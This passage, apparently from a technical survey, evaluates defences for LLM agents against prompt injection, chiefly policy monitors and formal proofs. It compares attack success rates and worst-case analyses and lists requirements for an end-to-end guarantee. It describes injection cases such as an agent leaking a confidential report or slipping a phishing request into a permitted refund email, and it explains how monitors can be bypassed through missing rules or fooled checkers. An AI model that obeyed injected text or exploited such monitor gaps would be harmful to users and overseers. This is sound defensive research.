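1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 per cent. Neither the error rate nor the number of calls comes from a measurement. Many such errors would also be harmless, or would only block a legitimate payment.

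The assumption that errors are independent across calls is doubtful even without an attacker, because one confusing document can supply the data for several calls. It is much less plausible with an attacker, who can reuse wording that fools the model or save it for a call that transfers money.

Even if the errors are not independent, the chance of at least one is no more than the sum of the chances for each call, which here is 40 per cent. But this limit depends on the 1 per cent error rate, which would normally come from ordinary data. The rate could be close to 100 per cent on text that an attacker has written to fool the model. A useful estimate would have to come from tests in which attackers know how the labelling works and can make many attempts.

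A missing rule can have the same result as a false label, even when the proofs are valid, as they were for all three policies described here. Agenra's original policy for the report required the email to be public but did not require its body to come from Sanitize. When the researchers replayed calls from their agent trials, five calls with the wrong kind of body passed. They added that requirement, and the monitor then rejected all five. The new policy still allows an agent to run Sanitize on an attacker's text and send the result to Alice. A third policy closes that gap by also requiring the input to Sanitize to come from the private report.

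### Measured attacks

An attack success rate measures the policy and the model's own resistance together. Progent's results on AgentDojo show how much the model matters.

| Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. If researchers tested a policy only with this model, the policy would appear to keep the attack success rate below 5 per cent even if it did nothing. Researchers therefore need to test the same model without the policy too, and the comparison is informative only if some attacks succeed without the policy.

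In Agenra's trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, so the trials could not show any security benefit. In trials with a Qwen model, the agent sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs without a monitor and in none with Agenra. A simpler, handwritten guard did equally well. The attacks still disrupted the work, since the agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in each case.

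Similarly, VeriGuard's results on Agent Security Bench do not show what its formal proof added. Attacks succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time without a defence and about 10 per cent of the time with a generated policy, and the rate had already reached zero before the proof. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but it blocked more legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 40 per cent of its tasks under this judge and 63 per cent under VeriGuard.

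Empirical tests are still necessary because they run the whole system and can reveal a mislabelled value, a badly written policy, or an agent that gives up after a refusal. But they cover only the attacks that researchers try. For example, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to prevent them.

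### Worst-case analysis

Sapien's figure of 93 to 95 per cent on AgentDojo comes from a worst-case analysis, which assumes that the attacker already controls the agent. The result therefore does not depend on the model's resistance to attack.

The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers reach each verdict. One example is enough to prove that a policy allows a harmful sequence. An attack that requires a forbidden tool is impossible as long as the monitor works. Tiffany and colleagues rely partly on failed searches for an attack, which are weaker evidence because a better search might have found one. Agenra avoids this weakness by searching exhaustively, but it covers only short sequences and the tool results that the researchers supplied.

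A worst-case result does not show how likely an attack is. A policy may permit a harmful sequence that no attacker could get a well-trained model to carry out. The analysis also covers only the goals on its list and depends on its assumptions. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the model writes the initial policy faithfully, so their figures do not include the risk that it misreads the request. They also exclude leaks by a compromised agent through the timing or order of permitted calls, and attacks that only get the agent to stop working.

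Harmful text inside a permitted message is difficult for both kinds of test. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund Dana and email her a short explanation. An attacker gets the agent to add a sentence asking Dana to confirm her bank password on a fake website. The tool and the recipient are correct, and the user asked for an email. A measured test would miss the attack if its scoring code checked only the recipient. A worst-case analysis would report that the attack is possible if someone had listed it as a goal, but it would report the same for almost any policy that lets the agent write freely.

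Sapien can use a model to check whether the message matches the task, but its worst-case analysis assumes that this model has been fooled. A fixed template for the email would prevent the attack, but the agent could no longer write the explanation. Where a template is too restrictive, researchers have to measure how often the checking model catches harmful text, including text from attackers who know how it works.

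### Requirements for an end-to-end guarantee

A guarantee that covers everything from the user's request to the change in the world would need all of the following to hold:

1. The policy agrees with the request in every situation that can arise.
2. The monitor's facts about arguments, provenance and earlier actions are true, or any errors only cause it to refuse.
3. Each tool does what its declaration says and nothing more.
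4. Every path to an effect passes through the monitor, and the tool runs exactly the call that the monitor approved.
5. The monitor and the software that translates policies for it are correct.
6. The approval and the facts behind it still hold when the change takes effect.

None of the four systems establishes all of these. Agenra comes closest on the fifth, but it relies on unproved Python code to translate its policies and leaves tool behaviour and data labels to the application's developers. Combining several verified components would not be enough either, because each component must guarantee the same facts that the next one assumes. For example, a proof that a payee came from "the transaction history" does not help apply a rule that distinguishes the bank's fields from the memo.

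For a narrow task such as the refund, much of this seems achievable with signed payment records, a refund template, an approval card and a final check by the bank. If the bank also kept the memo in a separate field, no model would have to label the account number. Engineers could prove most of the software correct, but they would still have to trust the bank's records and the user's device.

An open-ended assistant that writes emails and runs code could not get such a guarantee with current methods, because a model has to derive the policy from the request and some of the checks depend on a model's interpretation of other text. The best available claim would combine proofs about the monitor with error rates, measured under attack, for the models that supply its policy and facts.
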